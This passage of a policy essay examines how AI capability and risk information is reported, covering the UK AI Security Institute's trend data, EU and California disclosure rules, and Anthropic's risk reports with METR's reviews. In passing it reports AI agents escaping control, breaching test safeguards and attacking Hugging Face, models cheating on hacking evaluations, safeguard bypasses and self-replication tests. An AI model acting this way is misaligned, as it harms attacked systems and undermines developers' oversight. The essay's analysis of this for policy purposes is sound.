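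The chapter on capabilities uses "likely" and "plausible" without defining them on a scale. Its probabilities come from surveys of forecasters. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20 percent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 percent among "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18 percent if AI were to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. This conditional estimate is useful to officials because it identifies an event to watch for and shows how much that event would change the forecast.

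The edition also includes four OECD scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each has a historical parallel. For stalled progress, it is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and report little agreement among experts about which is most likely.

The four scenarios range from stagnation to AI that matches people at most mental work, and they have no probabilities. They can help a government plan for several futures, but nobody could score them afterwards, because almost any outcome would fit one of them. A survey that asked experts to divide 100 percent among the four would produce forecasts that could be scored. Repeating it each year would show whether experts were changing their minds after results such as METR's measurements in November 2026,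 which fit the two faster scenarios better than the two slower ones.

### "Experts disagree"

Several passages state that experts disagree and then set out each side with numbered references. For example, one side of the debate over whether businesses will adopt AI quickly points to its rapid uptake in some sectors, and the other argues that organisations and regulators take years to adapt. Readers can follow the references to find out who holds each view, but they can't tell whether experts are split evenly or 95 to 5. This is still a clear improvement on the 2002 white paper on Iraq, which attributed doubts about the aluminium tubes to "some" specialists.

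A table headed with the words "most experts agree" lists five kinds of task that AI can do and five that it can't. These are the accepted judgements that Joseph Martin wanted in a reference work, and the format makes them easy to find. The table doesn't show how many experts agreed or how their views were collected.

The "cannot" list includes carrying out multi-day projects independently. By November METR had put GPT-6 Astra's 50 percent time horizon at about a work week, so this item no longer holds for well-specified software tasks, though it may still hold for messier work. If each judgement had its own dated row, an editor could have updated this one in November without changing the other nine.

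### How confidential tests become trend lines

The UK AI Security Institute began testing models in November 2023. It shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies until the Trends Report came out on 18 December 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Trends Report combines results from more than 30 models. The UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025) describes it as a shared evidence base for government, industry and researchers. That purpose is close to that of basic intelligence, which also serves many users.

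To produce a trend line, testers usually run each task ten times with each model. A model that succeeds three times gets 0.3 for that task, and its score is the average across all tasks. The error bar comes from how much the results vary between tasks:

standard error = standard deviation / √(number of tasks)

With 25 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.08, or 8 percentage points. The institute then plots the best score so far against models' release dates, so the line rises only when a new model beats every earlier one.

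This kind of line can rise even when models aren't improving. Suppose ten equally capable models have a true score of 50 percent, and chance shifts each measured score by about 8 points. The best of the ten would average about 62 percent. The real effect is probably smaller, because all the models attempt the same tasks, and it is far too small to explain the main results:

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
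|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50%, late 2025 |
| Length of hacking task completed half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
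| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below PhD-level experts, 2022 | 60% above them, 2025 |
| Expert time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

Some of these figures are easy to misread. Experts scored 38 percent on the biology questions, so a model that does 60 percent better scores about 61 percent, which is far from perfect. Readers can work this out because the report gives the experts' score.

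Another result is that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus if they had access to AI rather than only the internet. That doesn't mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would imply 54 percent with AI. The report gives a confidence interval for the ratio (2.8 to 7.9) but not the two success rates, which would be more useful to most readers.

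The institute also warns that it may underestimate what models can do. Two weeks of work on the software around one model raised its hacking score by nearly 10 percentage points. The trend lines are therefore closer to a minimum than to a best estimate, like the command's count of enemy troops in Vietnam.

The institute says the report "should not be read as a forecast", and the report mostly avoids forecasting. The main exception is a statement in the introduction that the trend may plausibly lead to artificial general intelligence in the coming years. The statement gives no odds and would fit better in a separate estimate.

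### What aggregation hides

The Trends Report doesn't name the models or companies behind its results. It also withholds details of the high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Publishing combined results in this way is a form of tiered disclosure.

Outsiders can check some of the Trends Report. One chart uses a public software test, the institute has published a paper on its self-replication tasks, and the comparison of open and closed models uses data from METR and Artificial Analysis. Outsiders can't rerun the private chemistry and biology questions or find out whether one company accounts for most of the improvement. The charts anonymize models but place them by release date, so a specialist could probably guess many of the names. Unlike the officials who edited the Iraq white paper, the institute at least tells readers what kinds of information it left out.

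The missing names matter most for safeguards. The institute found that simple, widely available tricks could defeat the safeguards of some recent systems, while those of others took experts many hours to defeat. It attributes the difference mainly to how much effort companies put into their safeguards. A hospital choosing a chatbot would want to know which companies had made that effort, but couldn't find out from the report.

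Naming the weakest systems could direct attackers to them and make companies less willing to give the institute voluntary access. The first risk is small when the tricks are already public, because an attacker can try them on every model. A reasonable compromise would be to tell the company first and publish its name after a fixed delay, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

The UK AI Security Institute does name models elsewhere. Its list of posts for 2026 includes evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and, jointly with CAISI, the Chinese model Kimi K3. These evaluations are closer to CAISI's model-by-model reports and more useful for a reference baseline than the 2025 results, which don't name the models. Without those names, readers can't combine the two sets into one record.

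### Looking something up

The two reports meet some of the needs of a reference work:

| Need | International AI Safety Report | Frontier AI Trends Report |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed structure | Standard headings, but the 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects | Only one edition to judge by |
| Revision schedule | About yearly, with interim updates | "Regular editions" planned, but no second one listed by 25 November 2026 |
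| Sources for each entry | Numbered references throughout | Mostly the institute's own tests, some with secret methods |
| Ease of use | Arranged by topic, with a glossary | Arranged by topic, with a glossary but no model names |

To test the two reports, suppose an official consults them in December 2026 to find out whether an AI model can attack a computer network without human help. The summary of the *International AI Safety Report* gives a related fact, that an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition. The Trends Report is more direct. It describes a simulated network in which models increasingly managed the easiest of the first three stages but rarely the other two. The official would probably conclude that models could not yet carry out such an attack on their own.

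That answer was out of date by May. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed both of the institute's simulated network attacks. It succeeded in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other. The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. An earlier version with the same name had not completed both, so an entry would need a version field, like the one for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

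### How quickly the figures aged

The Trends Report's best-known figure went out of date just as quickly. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, a figure it published in December. By February its internal estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth from 2.8 to 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

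Some of this change may come from the choice of period. The 4.7-month figure covers the time since late 2024, when models trained to reason step by step appeared, while the Trends Report's chart goes back to early 2023. METR also got a shorter doubling time when it used a later starting year. To check whether its new figure depended on any one model, the institute left out each in turn and got between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

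The May post handles uncertainty well. It gives the old estimate beside the new one and states that the fitted curve is not a prediction. It also explains that the test is reaching its limit, because only six tasks take experts eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. To show how to read a typical result, the post says that Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80 percent of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in the test. An editor could copy that sentence into a reference baseline almost unchanged, marked as inferred.

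Yearly editions can't keep figures like these current. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* used evidence published before December 2025. If the next edition comes out in February 2027, that evidence will be about 14 months old. If task lengths double every 4.7 months, one measured at the cut-off would then be too low by a factor of eight. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that no comprehensive, continuously updated summary of AI capabilities exists, and they describe existing reviews, including their own, as "static snapshots".

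Much of the report goes out of date more slowly. Its explanations of how developers train models, and of why test scores often overstate practical usefulness, should last several editions. Under Martin's rule of revising when events require it, those chapters would stay on a yearly schedule and the measurements would move to a faster one.

Interim updates help keep the report's figures current. The second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published in November 2025, reported that at least 12 companies had frontier safety frameworks, more than double the earlier number. The February 2026 edition then included a similar count. But updates are separate documents, so someone who opens the old edition may not know that a figure has changed. No update to the 2026 edition is known, though one may exist.

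The institute's posts have the same weakness. In July 2026 it reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Anyone who uses the hacking trend from December 2025 would want to know whether cheating had raised those scores, and that information belongs beside the trend line. Each row of an online reference could show the current value, its date, the previous value and the reason for the change.

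### The UN panel

The UN also has a scientific panel on AI. According to Minkara, the General Assembly created it in August 2025, appointed its 40 members in February 2026, and requires it to report every year. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

The main headings of the UN scientific panel's preliminary report don't separate the present from the future. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subject areas, the first of which is "AI science, advances and trajectories". Readers therefore can't look up advances separately from trajectories, though the chapter's text may still distinguish them.

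The panel warned at the release that by the time evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. That is a good reason to publish estimates alongside the facts, but not to mix the two. The panel has also commented on events between reports. International Business Times UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026) reports that in September it raised concerns about AI agents that had breached safeguards during a security test involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In Kent's terms, these comments were closer to current intelligence than to a reference work.

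These publications are less independent of one another than they look. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, and the AI Security Institute runs the report's secretariat and publishes the Trends Report. The *International AI Safety Report* and the Trends Report also use METR's measurements, so when they agree on how fast models are improving, readers should check whether the agreement comes from separate tests or from the same METR data.

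## Reporting duties in the European Union and California

The UK AI Security Institute relies on AI companies to give it access voluntarily, but the European Union and California require companies by law to report on their most capable models. Under both laws, a company compiles one body of information and gives different parts of it to different readers. The EU's records have standard fields, so they are easy to compare, but few people are allowed to see them. California requires companies to publish more but lets each company choose its own format.

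### The EU's documentation form

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Companies can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply, although following it isn't conclusive proof. Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all these companies, while the third, on safety and security, is only for the few with the most advanced models.

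The transparency chapter comes with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Crosses beside each field show which of three readers it is for. They are the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator), the national authorities, and "downstream providers", the companies that build products on someone else's model. These are some of the fields:

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
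|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and release date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types of training data and where they came from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Amount of training data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Training compute | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Training time | In days | Range in months | No |
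| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Methods for finding bias in the training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Largest input the model accepts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hardware needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

Some readers of the form get rougher numbers than others. If DeepSeek filled it in for V4 Pro, the AI Office would see 1.6 trillion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. A national authority would see "more than 1 trillion" parameters and 30 trillion tokens. A company building on the model would see the parameter range but no token figure.

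Rounding can remove the detail that a reader needs. V4 Pro's estimated training compute is 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ for extra duties. A company could round this to the nearest power of ten and write 10²⁵, or keep only the exponent and write 10²⁴. A national authority couldn't tell from either figure which side of the threshold the model was on. Reporting ranges with a boundary at 10²⁵ would solve this without revealing the exact figure.

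The form consists almost entirely of records. Compute can be "measured or estimated", but a separate field records the method used. The form has no fields for test scores, incidents or risks. It covers how a company built a model, much as Epoch AI's database does, and includes the details that developers of the leading closed models usually leave out of their system cards.

Each company keeps its own copy of the form, so it is not yet a reference work. Regulators must ask for it, give a legal basis and a purpose, and request only the items they strictly need, so an official who wanted to compare ten models would have to justify ten requests. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office.

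Companies building on a model can get information more easily. The provider should proactively offer them their part of the documentation, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives a limit of 14 days unless there is a legitimate reason for delay. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, providers document each version of a model and keep the documentation available for ten years. With those records, someone could at least reconstruct the history of a model like V4 Pro, whose developer replaced it under the same name. The public gets a separate summary of the training data on a mandatory template, but the Code only recommends publishing the rest of the documentation.

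### The Safety and Security Model Report

Companies with the most advanced models also send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the EU market. The report covers "systemic risks", the AI Act's term for large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. Every company must consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

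The Model Report contains records and estimates. The company also writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it manages risk across its models and includes a forecast.

| Contents | Document | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Results of all relevant tests, with how the company ran, scored and elicited them | Model Report | Record |
| At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test | Model Report | Record |
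| Available reports from outside evaluators | Model Report | Mixed |
| Probability and severity of each systemic risk | Model Report | Estimate |
| Why the risks are acceptable, and what would undermine that conclusion | Model Report | Estimate |
| How future versions may differ in capabilities and behaviour | Model Report | Forecast |
| When the company expects a model to pass the highest risk tier it has reached so far | Framework | Forecast |

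The samples are especially useful. If a company reports that its model failed a biology test, an official can read five attempts and see whether the model lacked the knowledge, refused to answer or misunderstood the question. The AI Office can ask for more if five aren't enough.

The requirement to state what would undermine the conclusion resembles the rule on indicators in Directive 203. A company might write that a model's biological risk is acceptable unless a trial shows that beginners succeed more often with the model than without it.

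The Framework also sets sensible rules for forecasts. Companies may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must justify it and state their assumptions. They may draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other companies.

The rules for risk estimates are looser. The European Commission accepts percentages, but also labels such as "moderate" and combinations such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". The Code doesn't attach numbers to these words, so readers can interpret them differently, as Kent found with "serious possibility". Using a table like the one in Directive 203 would take companies almost no effort.

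Some items also combine facts and forecasts. One requires a description of how people have used the model and how the company expects them to use it. A company could answer both parts in one paragraph, which might leave readers unable to tell observed use from expected use. Splitting the item in two would prevent this.

The timing rules can unhelpfully separate a judgement from its evidence. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version at once. The interim version must contain the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, but not the full test results. The AI Office could therefore receive the conclusion three weeks before the evidence, with the model already on the market.

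Companies update a Model Report when something materially undermines the reasoning in it, such as a serious incident or new tools that make the model more capable. Each update has a version number, a date and a list of changes. This resembles Martin's rule of revising when events require it. For its most capable models, a company must also update the report at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, behaviour and means of acting haven't changed. An old date therefore doesn't show when anyone last checked the report.

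### What the EU public sees

The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company may leave out of the summary any material that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the Code doesn't require it to say what it has left out.

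A summary can lose caveats without readers noticing, as happened with the 2002 white paper on Iraq. A company could tell the AI Office that a risk was acceptable under three assumptions, then tell the public only that the risk was acceptable. The AI Office could compare the two versions, which is an advantage over 2002, but the public would have to rely on it to do so.

Companies don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model. This exemption saves work when a company releases a minor variant, but the safety case then depends on a comparison with an older model. The company still has to justify that comparison in its Model Report, which allows the AI Office, but not outsiders, to check it.

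### California's public and confidential reports

California's transparency reports are public, whereas similar disclosures under the AI Act go directly to regulators, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later training. This threshold is about ten times the estimate for V4 Pro. "Large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have the heaviest duties.

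| Document | Reader | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Public | How a large developer sets capability thresholds, tests for them and responds |
| Transparency report, all frontier developers | Public | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and contact details |
| Transparency report, large developers | Public | Also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
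| Internal-use summary | California's Office of Emergency Services | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models |
| Critical safety incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Date, short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use |
| Annual state report, from 2027 | Legislature and governor | Anonymous, combined information on incidents |

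The basic items in the transparency report are facts, and the risk summaries that large developers add are mostly estimates. The law lists the two groups separately, but a developer can publish both in one document, such as a system card. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the same fact may appear on page 2 of one company's report and page 150 of another's, or under a different name.

The law covers "foreseeable and material" risks of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It sets numerical thresholds for the harm but not for its probability. A developer that estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an incident has no rule for deciding whether the risk is material, and two developers could reasonably decide differently.

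The confidential summaries cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, which system cards may miss. A company can use a model for months before release, for example to write code or run experiments, and the model might evade the company's controls during that time. Large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. The state doesn't automatically get the full assessments, so an official who doubts a summary has to ask for more.

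SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This rule would be easier to enforce if reports separated records from estimates. A prosecutor can check whether a company ran a test it described, but would find it much harder to prove that a statement such as "we consider the risk low" was unreasonable when the company made it.

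### Redactions under SB 53

Developers may redact the documents they publish under SB 53, but only where necessary to:

- protect their trade secrets
- protect their own cybersecurity
- protect public safety
- protect US national security
- comply with federal or state law

The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

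These rules help readers of the open version judge why material is missing. If a developer writes, "We removed two paragraphs on how testers bypassed our biological safeguards, to protect public safety," readers know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust the description. Because the developer keeps the full text, the state could check the description against it later, for example during a lawsuit. A developer that expects such a check has more reason to be honest.

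SB 53's rules on redaction have two gaps. The law doesn't require developers to send the full text to the state, so nobody outside the company has to see it. The rules also don't cover summaries, and the law requires only summaries of the risk assessments. A developer could therefore leave an embarrassing caveat out of a summary without marking a redaction. Companies can do more than the law requires. Anthropic, for example, lets outside reviewers read the text it has redacted from its risk reports.

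### Filings and enforcement by late 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. No fine or public enforcement case under the Code's reporting provisions is known. Because companies submit their Model Reports in confidence, outsiders can't easily find out how many the AI Office has received or whether it has sent any back.

Much of the public reporting under California's SB 53 consists of system cards, which existed before the law. The confidential filings are harder to count, and the first annual report on incidents isn't due until 2027. No penalties under the law are known. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

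The law's best-known test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is plausible because, under the law's definition, an incident must generally involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but the behaviour must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

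The EU's Code has a lower threshold for cyberattacks. Its signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the model. If the company doesn't yet know something, it has to say so.

The attack led several people to reconsider California's law, SB 53. In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On 18 November the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading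 AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

Attorney General Rob Bonta also subpoenaed OpenAI in September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company in November. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is true, a duty to keep full records helps only when the state can also make the company hand them over.

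According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Many or all of these incidents may fall below SB 53's threshold. The state's first annual report could then show few incidents or none, and a reader might conclude that AI companies rarely lose control of their models. The state could avoid repeating the mistake of the 1967 troop count by printing its definition and adding a separate row for smaller incidents. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents that involve less powerful models, but it doesn't mention less serious incidents.

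### Three proposals from 2024

Researchers had proposed more ambitious systems before either set of rules took shape. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed that each national government keep a central database of frontier models. Developers would register a model before release and report its size, training compute, data, general design, security measures and test results. The registry wouldn't license models or set safety standards. It would be enforced mainly through other companies, which would have to check that a model was registered before using it.

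McKernon and colleagues argued that registries are common in other industries. The EU, for example, requires safety data on each chemical that companies make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps registries of drugs, medical devices and food facilities. These comparisons show that governments can run registries, but an AI registry would need more frequent updates, because an AI model's capabilities, unlike a chemical's properties, can change when someone finds a better way to prompt the model.

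Under the proposal, developers would update each entry or confirm that it was still accurate twice a year. This would show when each entry was last checked, which the EU's six-month rule can fail to do. To limit the work, developers could group models into families and maintain entries for only the most capable ones.

The United States has no known national registry of this kind. The EU's form includes most of the proposed fields on how a company built a model, but companies keep the completed forms. California adopted neither the central database nor the technical fields.

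*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) focuses on who should receive which information. Only governments would receive details of training runs and planned uses. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive information on risks, incidents and safeguards. Developers would receive other companies' reports only if they contributed their own, which would give them a reason to take part.

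Kolt and colleagues acknowledged that the two groups of information overlap. A method for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard, but it may also make the model more capable and commercially valuable. They didn't offer a precise rule for such cases. The EU form instead has a separate rule for each field, which takes longer to draft but leaves less room for later disputes.

The EU adopted the proposal's general idea of different versions for different readers, and Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the proposal, was a vice-chair of a working group that drafted the Code. But neither the Code nor SB 53 includes the proposed exchange among developers. A company that discovers a new way to bypass safeguards reports it to a regulator, and its competitors may not find out about it.

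The third proposal concerned "dual-use" capabilities, which people can use for both defence and attack. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) wanted Congress to name a federal coordinator who would receive evidence of such capabilities and pass it to the agencies able to respond. For example, if a developer found before release that its model could break into a certain kind of industrial control system, the coordinator could warn the agencies that protect power plants while there was still time to fix the flaw.

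O'Brien and colleagues also described how reporting could fail. Experts they interviewed thought the definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies afraid of liability might then report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while those afraid of losing legal protection might report too little. California's threshold is clear, but it also produces few reports because it is very high.

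The proposal built on mandatory reports under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. No federal coordinator like the one proposed is known to exist. California's Office of Emergency Services does a small part of the job by receiving incident reports from developers and the public, which it can pass to the federal government. But it learns of incidents only after they happen, while the coordinator was supposed to hear about a capability before anyone misused it.

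### Burdens, leaks and comparable records

The EU form doesn't look very burdensome. Its recommended answers add up to about 3,000 words, and a company that has just trained a model should know most of the answers. The Model Report takes far more work, much of it in running the tests, which the Code requires to be state of the art. Companies can refer to reports they have already sent, and small companies may give less detail.

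SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws. A company that sells in all three states and the EU must follow four sets of definitions and deadlines. One common form would reduce that burden for companies and make the records easier for outside readers to compare.

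The risk of leaks is a more serious objection to the Model Reports than to the form. A full set of reports would describe every leading company's security measures and its plans for the next six months, and the random samples might include dangerous biological or hacking advice. A thief could get all of it by breaking into one office. California runs less risk because it collects only summaries, but its officials have less to check. The EU could leave the most dangerous samples on company premises and send inspectors to read them there.

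The basic figures are much safer to share. The EU could publish the rough versions that national authorities may already request, such as the parameter range and the order of magnitude of training compute. Epoch AI's "Speculative" estimates span a nearly thousandfold range, so even the correct order of magnitude would be a large improvement. Rivals would learn little they couldn't already guess. A company with a good reason to withhold a figure could mark the omission and explain it, as SB 53 requires for redactions.

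Publishing test results does not make them comparable, because neither SB 53 nor the Code prescribes a common set of tests. An official with ten complete Model Reports might find ten different biology tests. Ziosi describes SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence by trusting companies to manage risks and letting government verify their claims, and argues that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Without shared tests, officials can verify whether each company described its own results accurately, but they cannot tell from those results which model is more dangerous.

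The Code offers one way to get comparable results. Companies must give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Companies may not normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator could run the same tests on several companies' models and publish each score with its test conditions in one table, without needing any company's confidential report.

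## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's outside reviews

An official couldn't use a published table of test scores to tell which models were safe to release, even if one evaluator had run the same tests on every company's models, because scores don't show how well a company's safeguards work or who is likely to misuse a model. Anthropic tries to answer that question directly in the risk reports it has published since February 2026, which combine test results, safeguards and forecasts in a single argument about whether the risk is acceptable. This is the main alternative to separating facts from judgements, and there is a good case for it.

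### The case for a single argument

Evidence is of little use until someone connects it to a decision. Suppose a company's model can answer 90 percent of a set of dangerous biology questions, but its safeguards block 99 of every 100 such requests. A downloadable model with no safeguards can answer only 60 percent. Someone who asked each model 100 of these questions would get about one correct answer from the company's model and 60 from the downloadable one. A reference table of test scores would still rank the company's model as more dangerous.

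Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires its risk reports to explain how capabilities, safeguards and threat models (the specific ways a model might cause harm) fit together. Some facts are hard to interpret without that explanation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August 2026 report disclosed that the filters had been off for these chats for eleven months. In a reference work, the number of chats would be alarming on its own. A reader also needs to know what the contractors were asking and whether an outsider could have gained the same unfiltered access.

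A single argument also gives critics something definite to attack. In its February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, and had counted one missing response as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests, supported it.

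If Anthropic had published the survey in a list of facts, METR could have corrected the count but could not have objected that the survey was too weak to support the conclusion, because there would have been no conclusion. METR's point about partial automation also criticized the reasoning, and by November that point was the main issue.

But the miscount was an error of fact, and METR had non-public material. A published table of responses would have let anyone find the error. So a company can make one argument and still put the supporting facts in a separate annex, as a scientific paper may come with its data.

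### What the policy requires

Anthropic adopted the policy voluntarily and issued the current version on 8 July 2026. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its publicly available models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. If it finds between reports that an internal model poses such risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

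The policy lists "factual information" and "risk analyses" under separate headings. The facts include test results and the safeguards in place on a stated date. The analyses cover the remaining risk from each threat, the overall risk, and whether the benefits justify it. The division is rough, since the factual list also includes a discussion of how effective the safeguards are, which is a judgement.

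Different readers get different versions:

| Reader | Version |
|---|---|
| At least 200 employees | Complete |
| Other employees with regular clearance | Minimal redactions |
| Outside reviewers | Redacted only to obey the law or protect the company's legal rights |
| Public | Redacted for legal reasons, trade secrets, public safety or privacy |

Anthropic says it will disclose every redaction in the public version and try to give a brief reason. These rules don't cover evidence that the company only summarises. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the section, from the February report, relied substantially on non-public evidence, although Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in it. METR did not review whether leaving the evidence out was appropriate.

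Outside review is required only when a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research.

This rule requires an outside review only after the company concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. If the company wrongly concludes that no model has crossed it, the rule doesn't require the review that could catch the mistake. Anthropic reduced this problem in April 2026 by allowing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, to request a review at any time. According to The Next Web, the trust had not requested one for the August report.

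### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published that report on 14 August, with a coverage date of 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, and had disclosed an unreleased model that appeared stronger than its best public one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed these disclosures but criticised Anthropic for conceding objections without changing its conclusions. This is a weakness of the single argument, since its authors can mention inconvenient evidence and still reach the verdict they expected.

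On automated research, Anthropic said that AI was making its work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Under its policy, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" double the normal rate of progress and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

"Double" means two years of normal progress in one. In the policy's example, a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain. To double that pace, it would have to achieve an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

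The private version of the August report expressed less certainty than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that its central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought the estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

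The public sentence accurately described the central estimate. But if an estimate is just below two and is as likely to be too low as too high, the true figure has nearly an even chance of being above two. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance somewhat, but "not yet" suggests that the chance is close to zero. As with the 2002 white paper on Iraq, the public got a firmer statement than insiders did.

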